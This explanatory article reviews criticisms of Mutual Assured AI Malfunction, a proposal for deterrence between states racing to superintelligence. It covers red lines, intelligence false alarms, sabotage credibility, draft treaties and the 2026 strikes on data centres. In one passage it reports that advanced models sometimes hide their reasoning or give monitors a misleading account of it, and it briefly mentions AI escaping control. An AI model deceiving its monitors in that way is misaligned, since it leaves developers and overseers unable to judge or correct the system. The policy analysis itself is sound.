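# Criticisms of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: Detection, Red Lines, Credible Sabotage and Escalation

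## What the proposal says and what deterrence requires

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that develop advanced AI. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, set it out in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state that tries to win a race to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation should keep it from trying. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which each side can still destroy the other after taking the first blow.

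### The argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence endangers every other state, whether or not the rival can control it. A state that controlled one could develop and deploy new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. This might give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not effectively resist. If a state lost control of one, everyone would be at risk, including its allies. Promises of peaceful use do little to help. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) point out that such promises from the United States would not reassure Russia.

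On this account, the most likely route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. A lead of a few months is tolerable in ordinary conditions, but during a recursion, research would run at machine speed and a rival a few months behind might never catch up.

The next premise is that states are able to disable a threatening AI project. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a racing developer would rather spend on the race. Since states also have a motive to disable such a project, the proposal's conclusion is that they will. A government that foresees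 this has much less reason to race.

Critics dispute the proposal's first premise, that a decisive gap would open, as well as its later steps. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt this premise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 critique. Capabilities might keep rising at a pace that rivals can match, as they did from 2022 to 2025, when China trailed the United States by about six months. China might steal the leading model. Rivals' nuclear forces might also survive anything the leader could do to them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the point about pace by arguing that recursive AI development would make past gaps a poor guide.

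Specialists disagree about whether AI could make nuclear forces vulnerable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe worries that AI could locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, but also the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures. MAIM can work despite much of this uncertainty, because a state may act on the fear of domination whether or not that fear is well founded.

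### The escalation ladder and the stabilising measures

The paper's authors do not imagine that states would go straight to missiles. They offer an example of an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps from mild to severe:

1. Espionage, in which a state watches a rival's project without touching it.
2. Covert sabotage, in which it secretly degrades the project.
3. Overt cyberattack, in which it disrupts the project's infrastructure openly, by digital means.
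4. Kinetic attack, in which it uses physical force against that infrastructure.
5. Broader hostilities, in which it threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

In the proposal, a "maiming attack" is any attack meant to disrupt a rival's project, from covert tampering to an air strike. Each step up the list crosses a threshold the other side could recognise: from watching to interfering, from hidden to open, from digital to physical, and from AI assets to other assets.

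The idea of an escalation ladder comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. His 1965 book *On Escalation* contained a ladder of forty-four rungs and six thresholds, which The Harvard Crimson (1965) summarized as running from an "ostensible crisis" to "spasm war". Kahn meant it as a convenient list of a strategist's options. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he stressed that many paths lead from a small crisis to all-out war and that states need not follow any of them.

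An escalation ladder gives the target chances to back down, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It also lets an attacker who does not know whether mild measures will work find out by trying them first.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the basic dynamic would arise by itself but would be dangerous if left alone. They therefore propose measures to steady it:

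- States tell each other in advance what their ladders look like.
- They tie the threat of sabotage to concrete national security interests.
- They hold continuing talks on red lines (a red line is the act or threshold that a state says will trigger its response) and revise them as the technology changes.
- They build AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would endanger fewer people.
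- They refrain from hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation.
- They open their projects to verification, for example through AI-assisted inspections of data centres and checks on where AI hardware is located.

The minimal version needs no treaty because it relies on espionage and unilateral threats. Hendrycks and Khoja want the arrangement to develop into verified agreements, and they intend it to last only some years, until states can move to something more stable. The restraint on hardening is the oddest item on the list, because it requires a government to deliberately leave its most valuable technical projects exposed to its main adversary.

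### A forecast and a recommendation

Much of the dispute over MAIM involves two claims, a descriptive one that states will behave as it describes and a normative one that they should preserve the conditions that make this possible. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the two, and they critiqued only the descriptive claim. A commenter who defended the paper beneath their article granted that this "could have been clearer" and then restated both claims. The commenter's descriptive claim was that states can already watch and cripple large AI projects, and that a large gap in capabilities would give them reason to. The normative claim was that states should keep their projects mutually vulnerable even if AI comes to need less centralised hardware or governments start to guard it better.

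Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later split the descriptive claim into three premises and roughly estimated the probability of each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely). The second is that, given the first, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60%). The third is that, given the first two, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Multiplying these gives a probability of roughly 25% that all three hold.

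The figures are one analyst's judgement. The second premise counts only delay caused by actual attacks, so it excludes cases in which the threat alone keeps the United States from racing, which is the purpose of deterrence. Delaney discusses that possibility, but the 25% is closer to the chance that sabotage happens and works than to the chance that the threat makes sabotage unnecessary.

Delaney names three other considerations on which the normative claim depends: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with or without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is hopeless without a long pause might welcome MAIM despite the danger of war, but someone who fears nuclear war above all might expect MAIM and still want to prevent it. Supporters of MAIM would therefore keep data centres remote and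 moderately secure, while opponents would harden them and commit the United States to severe retaliation.

The distinction between forecast and recommendation also limits one of the proponents' main defences. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, warned that states might attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. If so, the warning does not count against the forecast, but proponents still need a separate argument that escalation ladders, talks and inspections would make early attacks less likely.

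### What deterrence requires

Abecassis tests most explicitly whether the arrangement could work. MIRI published his essay in a series whose writers speak for themselves, not for the whole institute. He defines deterrence as attaching penalties to an action to make it less attractive, and uses Taiwan to illustrate its parts. The United States is trying to deter China from a large-scale attack on the island. The implicit red line is the start of the attack, and the threat is possible military intervention and severe economic consequences.

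A state can deter an action by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail. The standard example is arming an ally so that an invasion would probably not succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens losses beyond the failure of the action, such as economic sanctions after an invasion, so that even a successful aggressor ends up worse off. Strategists often consider credible denial more stable and less escalatory than punishment, but it has to make failure close to certain. MAIM begins as denial, since sabotage aims to stop a rival's AI project, and becomes punishment at the top of the escalation ladder, where a state threatens non-AI assets.

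Drawing on *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, who also co-wrote the RAND critique, Abecassis lists seven conditions for success:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterrer is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the deterrer is willing to do so, despite the cost to itself.
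6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival's decisions respond to costs and benefits.

The last condition requires only that a government weigh consequences at all, not that it be perfectly rational. The sixth is harder to meet than in most cases of deterrence, because MAIM's proponents describe the prize as lasting dominance over all opposition. Abecassis concludes that MAIM as written falls short, mainly on the red lines, but also because he expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it.

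### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney used a different yardstick. They listed seven factors that in their view make MAD work, and asked whether MAIM has them.

| What makes MAD work | The critics' verdict on MAIM |
|---|---|
| A clear red line: the launch of a nuclear attack | Missing. AI progress is gradual, and no single step resembles a launch |
| Clear visibility of an incoming attack | Missing. A state might conceal a project, or rivals might misjudge how dangerous it is |
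| Clear attribution of the attack | Missing. Attacks that use AI could be hard to trace |
| Retaliatory forces that survive a first strike | Uncertain. Nobody knows what advanced AI attacks could disable |
| A retaliatory strike that almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain. Developers can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere |
| Weapons that stay under their owner's control | Uncertain. Advanced AI might escape control |
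| Strong mutual understanding of the whole dynamic | Missing so far |

The fourth row carries most of the weight in nuclear strategy, and a little algebra shows why. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, treats a nuclear first strike as a gamble. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, V the prize if it does, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. The attacker is indifferent when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so striking pays only if the prize exceeds

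V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. The prize must exceed 102 if the chance of disarming the enemy, π, is 50%, and 1,920 if it is 5%. Secure retaliatory forces push π towards zero, and the required prize towards infinity. In the paper's model, a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) lacks this safeguard, because a winner that controls its AI dominates in every domain and leaves the loser no means to retaliate.

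Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on preemption and never relied on retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that perceives an imminent threat disrupts its rival's project before the project can deliver any advantage. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has less reason to start, whoever the saboteur might be.

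The fourth row therefore does not apply, and neither does the third as Wildeford and Delaney stated it. A saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike, because it moves first. Attribution still matters in one respect, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early, mild attacks to communicate their rising discomfort. An anonymous attack can set a project back, but the victim cannot tell from the attack alone whose demand to meet.

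The fifth row still applies, but to whether sabotage works rather than whether a counterstrike lands. The formula suggests how much depends on this. Here π is the chance that a project survives sabotage, and D is what the racing state loses if it does not. Under pure denial, D may be little more than the project itself. If D drops from 100 to 1 and the chance of survival is 5%, the prize that makes racing worthwhile falls from 1,920 to 39. A state that believes it is competing for permanent dominance could easily value the prize at more than 39.

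Red lines and visibility are also still needed, since a state that strikes first has to know what to strike and when. Jason Ross Arnold's critique in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), centres on visibility, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. The commenter who defended the paper conceded that limited visibility and doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than MAD. The commenter thinks neither is a problem yet, while security is poor and frontier data centres are few, but expects both to become problems eventually.

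The two remaining rows concern loss of control and mutual understanding. Loss of control is a weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons, but under MAIM it is also a reason to sabotage a reckless project. Mutual understanding is something governments would have to build. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to follow strategic realities, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in American policy. The strategy it proposes would use sanctions and diplomatic penalties to deter attacks on American AI, whereas MAIM treats such attacks as part of a stable order.

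Almost all of Abecassis's checklist still applies after the reply, because none of its seven conditions mentions retaliation or attribution. A state that plans to preempt must still set a red line its rival cannot evade, detect when the rival crosses it, and have a form of sabotage that works.

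## Detecting a dangerous project and setting a red line

Under MAIM, a state has to judge a rival's unfinished project from a distance and decide whether to attack it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect espionage to supply much of the evidence. They think this will be easy, and write that a state needs only an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, to spy on most AI companies. Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, agrees that states will look for evidence but doubts that they will find what they need.

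### What a rival can see

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but Arnold thinks MAIM relies on them too heavily because they are imperfect proxies for progress. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American developers used for their leading models, and partly credited better algorithms. Anyone judging DeepSeek by its hardware would have underrated it, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

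On the other side, Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. Both findings can be true. Across models that differ a millionfold in computing power, the amount used will predict performance very well, even if clever design lets some developers match rivals who use several times more. But a saboteur has to compare a few projects near the frontier, where a factor of three or four can decide who is ahead.

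Arnold also worries that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts clearly understood it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence that lasts minutes, hours or days, and doubts that espionage or inspections could keep up.

AI development is also spread over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, plus others in allied countries. China would probably find it easier to detect a rival's project, since security at American companies is lax. Chinese firms increasingly release their models openly, which helps American analysts, but they are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. The United States would therefore probably have to rely more on guesswork than China would.

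Finally, spying can speed up the spy's own side, because an agent who reads a rival's research notes to judge its progress can also bring the methods home. Arnold expects both states to respond with secrecy and counterespionage, and perhaps with disinformation that makes their projects look less advanced than they are. The commenter who defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article viewed theft more favorably, because stealing a model narrows the gap between states and so arguably counts as a maiming attack. The example escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise places the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the covert sabotage rung, one above espionage. A company that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell whether its rival is still spying or has moved on to sabotage.

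### False alarms and missed projects

Poor visibility leads to both false positives and false negatives. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is racing ahead, and prepares sabotage, when China is only building a national cloud computing service. In his example of a false negative, American agencies miss a powerful new model architecture and do not respond.

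A calculation shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of suspected projects are truly dangerous, and that an intelligence agency flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. For 1,000 suspected projects, this gives:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

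Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects, or about 30%, are dangerous. The agency classifies most projects correctly, but there are so many harmless ones that its 10% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. Catching every dangerous project would raise the share of correct flags only to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 81%. At the original error rates, 89% of flags would be correct if half of all suspected projects were dangerous.

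An agency therefore most needs a way to recognise harmless projects, and AI makes this hard. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. Nuclear technology has distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but to learn what an AI data centre is doing, a foreign government would have to look into its rival's commercial and military secrets.

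In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states may misjudge each other. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that competitive pressure already leads developers to cut corners on safety and security. Under MAIM, transparency could help states avoid misjudging each other, but a faster race leaves foreign analysts less time to correct a false alarm.

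### Where to draw the line

Even with better intelligence, states would still have to decide which facts should trigger an attack. The proponents' main candidate is an intelligence recursion. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. The AI-assisted research already under way at companies does not count.

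Critics doubt that a rival could tell when AI-assisted research becomes recursive self-improvement. Wildeford and Delaney call this a problem of salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps so small that none clearly crosses the line. Abecassis expects AI to speed up researchers' work by smoothly increasing amounts, so no step would obviously justify an attack if the previous one had not.

He also objects that the line comes too late, because permitted uses, such as autonomous software development, are only a short step from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that rivals must be able to detect and respond to a violation within the breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a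 country with limited computing power. Barnett and Scher think that states might then have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, which rivals would find hard to verify.

An obvious response is to move the line back, from running automated researchers to developing the capabilities they need. Abecassis sees several difficulties with this:

- Capabilities advance together. A developer who wants a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher, so a line broad enough to stop the second would stop the first.
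- Developers cannot predict capabilities well, even in a narrow field. They have not been able to forecast, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities.
- Models keep improving after their initial training, through further training and through software that lets them act as agents. A model that passes a test early on may later become dangerous.

A foreign government would face all of these problems with less information than the developer has.

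*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on espionage alone. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to monitor the red line, but cannot make the credible threat that would secure them unless it can already monitor the line. The one way out he sees is to threaten targets the state can already identify, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. This would be blackmail, which he calls seemingly unprecedented and expects states to resist.

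The circularity Abecassis describes is less of a problem if espionage already reveals something about a rival's projects. A state with rough intelligence can make an imprecise threat, gain some access, and use that access to improve its intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will develop this way. But rough intelligence produces many false alarms, so some of the early threats would target developers who had nothing dangerous to disclose.

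### Automated research as a line in late 2026

By late 2026, AI companies had automated enough of their work for this red line to be tested. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

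OpenAI had not crossed the proposed line. The company maintained that humans were still central to AI development, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). But its figures closely resemble the gradual advance that the critics described. If China had set its red line at agents completing half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI would have been at 46% in October, on a measure that depends on estimates of how long each task would take a person. A government would struggle to justify a cyberattack by the difference between 46% and 50%. Waiting for 100% is no better, because agents that handle most of the work could speed up research greatly while people still do the rest.

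Outside observers also know these numbers only because OpenAI chose to publish them. Satellite images of a data centre cannot show whether the agents inside are doing AI research or serving customers, or how often a person steps in to help them. To track either, a foreign intelligence service would need continuing access to the company's internal records.

The models that matter most may also be out of public view. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reports that people in and around the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A rival that tests public products will therefore underestimate what the companies have, and if they stop releasing their best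 models, it will lose even this delayed indicator. A recursion would happen inside a company, so a developer could cross the red line without releasing anything.

The same report shows that these secrets are hard to keep. Many people talked to a journalist, and the companies have shown off some of the unreleased models' abilities, as when an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A foreign intelligence service could presumably learn at least as much. But it is easier to find out that a powerful model exists than to find out what it is doing. Mills's sources say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading account of it. The developer may therefore misjudge its own system, and a spy who relies on its stolen assessments would make the same mistakes.

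### The proponents' replies

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about speed by pointing out that, in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. They think this gives rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. If they are right about the projections, Bostrom's takeoff of hours or days is not the case to plan for.

But a rival's time to respond starts running when the recursion begins, whether or not anyone has noticed. *Superintelligence Strategy* supposes that even a modest recursion might speed up research tenfold and fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, a developer would gain nine months on its rivals every month. In about three weeks it could add six months to its lead, as much as the whole American lead over China that Wildeford and Delaney described in 2025. A six-month lead is not superintelligence, so a rival might still act in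 time, but not if it spent many weeks unsure whether the recursion was real.

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a recursion might be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line. In that case, they say, inspections and other transparency measures would help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. This concedes much of the objection and makes the argument depend on measures that states have not yet agreed on.

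Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about vagueness by arguing that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws that rely on words such as "reasonable" also constrain people's behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful.

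This is a good answer to the objection that deterrence requires an exact line. It also helps against salami slicing, because a developer that does not know where the line is cannot safely stop just short of it. The examples are less helpful on detection. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed or Beijing invaded Taiwan, so only the response is uncertain. Abecassis notes that the United States keeps its Taiwan policy ambiguous, so Beijing may not know how Washington would react. With AI research, a government might be unsure whether the forbidden act had taken place at all. A court can settle whether someone behaved reasonably after hearing evidence from both sides, but the United States and China have no such court.

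Hendrycks and Khoja add that states can keep clarifying their red lines through talks, and that if talks fail, early escalation can signal that a rival has crossed one. Talks would help with communication, because governments could discuss developments as they arise without having to foresee them all. They would help less with monitoring, because a state that understands its rival's red line perfectly can still cross it in secret.

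Early escalation works as a message only if the target notices it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes an attack harder to recognize. A company that mistakes an attack for faulty chips will repair the chips and continue training. A state that wants to send a message must therefore give up some of the secrecy that makes covert sabotage attractive.

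### Better indicators and inspections

Arnold wants to repair MAIM rather than abandon it. He would have states track new algorithms, new architectures and ways to learn from less data, as well as talent and energy. Using more indicators could substantially reduce false alarms. In the illustration above, if the agency acted only when a second indicator, as accurate as the first and with unrelated errors, also flagged a project, the share of flagged projects that are dangerous would rise from 30% with one indicator to 77% among those flagged by both. However, the agency would miss 18 of the 50 dangerous projects instead of 10.

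But the errors might well be related, because a rival that wants to hide its progress will try to mislead every indicator at once. Algorithms and architectures are also much harder to observe than buildings. To learn about them, a spy usually has to obtain the knowledge that would let his own country catch up, which raises Arnold's worry about espionage again.

Inspections could avoid this if the inspectors learned only what they needed to know. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems examine a developer's code and commands on site and report only whether the project complies with agreed limits. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible, and expect it to help in the far future, when AI development may need less centralised hardware. Arnold objects that a project could pass critical thresholds before such tools exist. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI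 Compute* still found that international proposals depend on technology that is not ready for the purpose, including meters on chips that record how much computation they do, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and ways to verify compliance without exposing private information.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise through a cartel of leading states and companies that enforces common standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks for military systems. This might make ordinary arms control easier, but it would do little for MAIM, because a private company could start a recursion for purely commercial reasons.

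Barnett and Scher point out that governments can improve visibility through monitoring agreements like the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed states to fly reconnaissance missions over each other's territory. Governments can also lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher note that a regime with both measures would resemble an agreed system for halting AI development more than a standoff.

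### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis similarly would draw the red line at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, well before anyone builds a dangerous model. Inspectors can count chips without having to predict what a model will be able to do, and a numerical limit leaves less room for salami slicing. He acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

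MIRI's technical governance team, including Abecassis, has since worked this approach into a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and set these limits:

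- The coalition bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It must approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Smaller runs need no approval.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

If an H100 sustains about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, 16 of them would need roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a secret project of that size would make slow progress. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in under two months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers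 and intelligence. Scher and colleagues hope this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The plan would require large sacrifices. The draft would forbid new models trained with as much compute as developers had already used by early 2025 for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up beneficial capabilities and the American lead, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and could leak sensitive information through inspections. The plan also needs a treaty, whereas one of MAIM's main attractions is that it can begin without one. The plan keeps sabotage only as a last resort, after diplomacy and sanctions, and its proponents concede that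 the political will for it does not yet exist.

Delay makes the plan harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues designed it to limit training, assuming developers would stop before building dangerous models. They warn that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments will also need more invasive measures to control how developers run existing models. OpenAI's figures for October 2026 suggest that this point is getting closer. Once it arrives, inspectors would have to distinguish research agents from customer traffic on the same chips. Abecassis had hoped to avoid such monitoring by drawing the line earlier.

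## Making a threat of sabotage that works and is believed

Suppose a state has found a dangerous project, and its rival knows where the red line is. A threat of sabotage will deter the rival only if the rival expects the attack to do serious damage and believes the state would carry it out, and critics doubt both.

### How much damage sabotage could do

Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, argues that sabotage would delay a project more than stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before training ended. They could then resume from the last good version. They would lose the work done since that version, plus the time needed to find and fix the fault.

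Destroying hardware does more lasting harm, but the attack has to reach enough of it. Abecassis gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11% of those it could have. If an attack destroyed 11% of a developer's chips, and progress depended only on computing power, a year's work would take about thirteen and a half months. AI hardware may also be harder to attack widely than centrifuges, because it varies in design and different organisations run it. Staff who saw an attack spreading could turn off the power.

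Missiles and drones have the same coverage problem. In his early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the RAND critique's claim that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it altogether.

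Proponents argue that a threat of sabotage can work because frontier data centres are few and exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. Such a blockade could be part of the initial sabotage and could also slow recovery, since a developer can't rebuild a data centre without chips.

Mazarr seems to be counting hundreds of targets across a country's whole AI industry, while the proponents count only the few sites large enough for a frontier project. A saboteur might interrupt a recursion by hitting only those few. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that the developer could move training to other facilities, and to prevent that, the saboteur would need to hit a set of targets closer to Mazarr's.

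Delay might still be enough, because MAIM is meant to keep any state from gaining a decisive lead, and a six-month setback would cancel a six-month lead. In a recursion that ran at ten times the normal pace, each lost month would set the developer back by ten months of ordinary progress. But the saboteur would have to keep attacking a developer that learned from every attack, while protecting its own project from sabotage.

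In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out a crisis, Abecassis saw the American and Chinese sides often sabotage each other's projects covertly, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. He had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but he cautions that the sample is limited. The result of a game also depends on what its designers and players assume about sabotage, so these games are better evidence of what informed people find plausible than of what would happen.

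### The Gulf strikes of 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the UAE strikes knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in AWS's UAE region, which are separate groups of facilities meant to back each other up. These were apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centres, according to Jeremy Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

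A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub there with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its backup design could withstand (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). AWS promised its customers there another update in early 2027.

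This supports the proponents' claim that data centres are vulnerable, since one of the world's richest companies could not restore these sites in six months. Data centres also depend on exposed equipment such as cooling units and generators, so an attacker can shut one down without hitting the computer halls.

The evidence on recovery favours the critics. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Haranas (2026) quotes AWS as stating that most customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. An AI developer could save its models in the same way, since a trained model is a set of files, but replacing the computing power would be harder. Most cloud customers need only a small share of another region's capacity, while a frontier project needs an enormous number of chips, and an AWS partner told Haranas that computing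 capacity was scarce. The strikes do not show how quickly such a project could resume.

After Iranian attacks, the UAE will probably spread most of a planned 5-gigawatt AI project across the country instead of building it on a single campus in Abu Dhabi, according to sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are also considering air defences, underground facilities, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The plan may not be final, and nobody has said publicly what it would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, maintains that work is progressing as planned. If the UAE does put large AI data centres underground, this will weaken the claim by proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction that developers cannot easily do so.

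In April, Iran had released a video threatening the project's first phase. It included an accurate map of a site whose location was not public, which suggests that large data centres are hard to hide. Iran was not demanding that the UAE stop developing AI, so this was not a test of MAIM. But the UAE seems to have responded to the danger by dispersing and hardening its project, which would make future attacks less effective.

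### How likely failure has to be

The earlier formula for a nuclear first strike can be adapted to show how effective sabotage would have to be to deter a race. Let *p* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, *V* the value of winning, *L* the added cost to the racer if sabotage stops it, and *S* the value of restraint. Racing pays when

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* > *S*

so deterrence requires

*p* > (*V* − *S*) / (*V* + *L*)

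The table gives the result for some made-up values.

| Case | *V* | *L* | *S* | Deterrence needs *p* above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs little beyond the project | 100 | 10 | 20 | 73% |
| The saboteur adds a heavy punishment | 100 | 100 | 20 | 40% |
| Restraint is worth more | 100 | 10 | 60 | 36% |
| The prize is ten times larger | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Halting costs the same as being sabotaged | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

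The last row represents an objection from Rehman and his RAND colleagues, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts development or suffers a maiming attack, so it may as well race, which at least offers some chance of winning. In the model, racing is then better than halting at any *p* below 100%.

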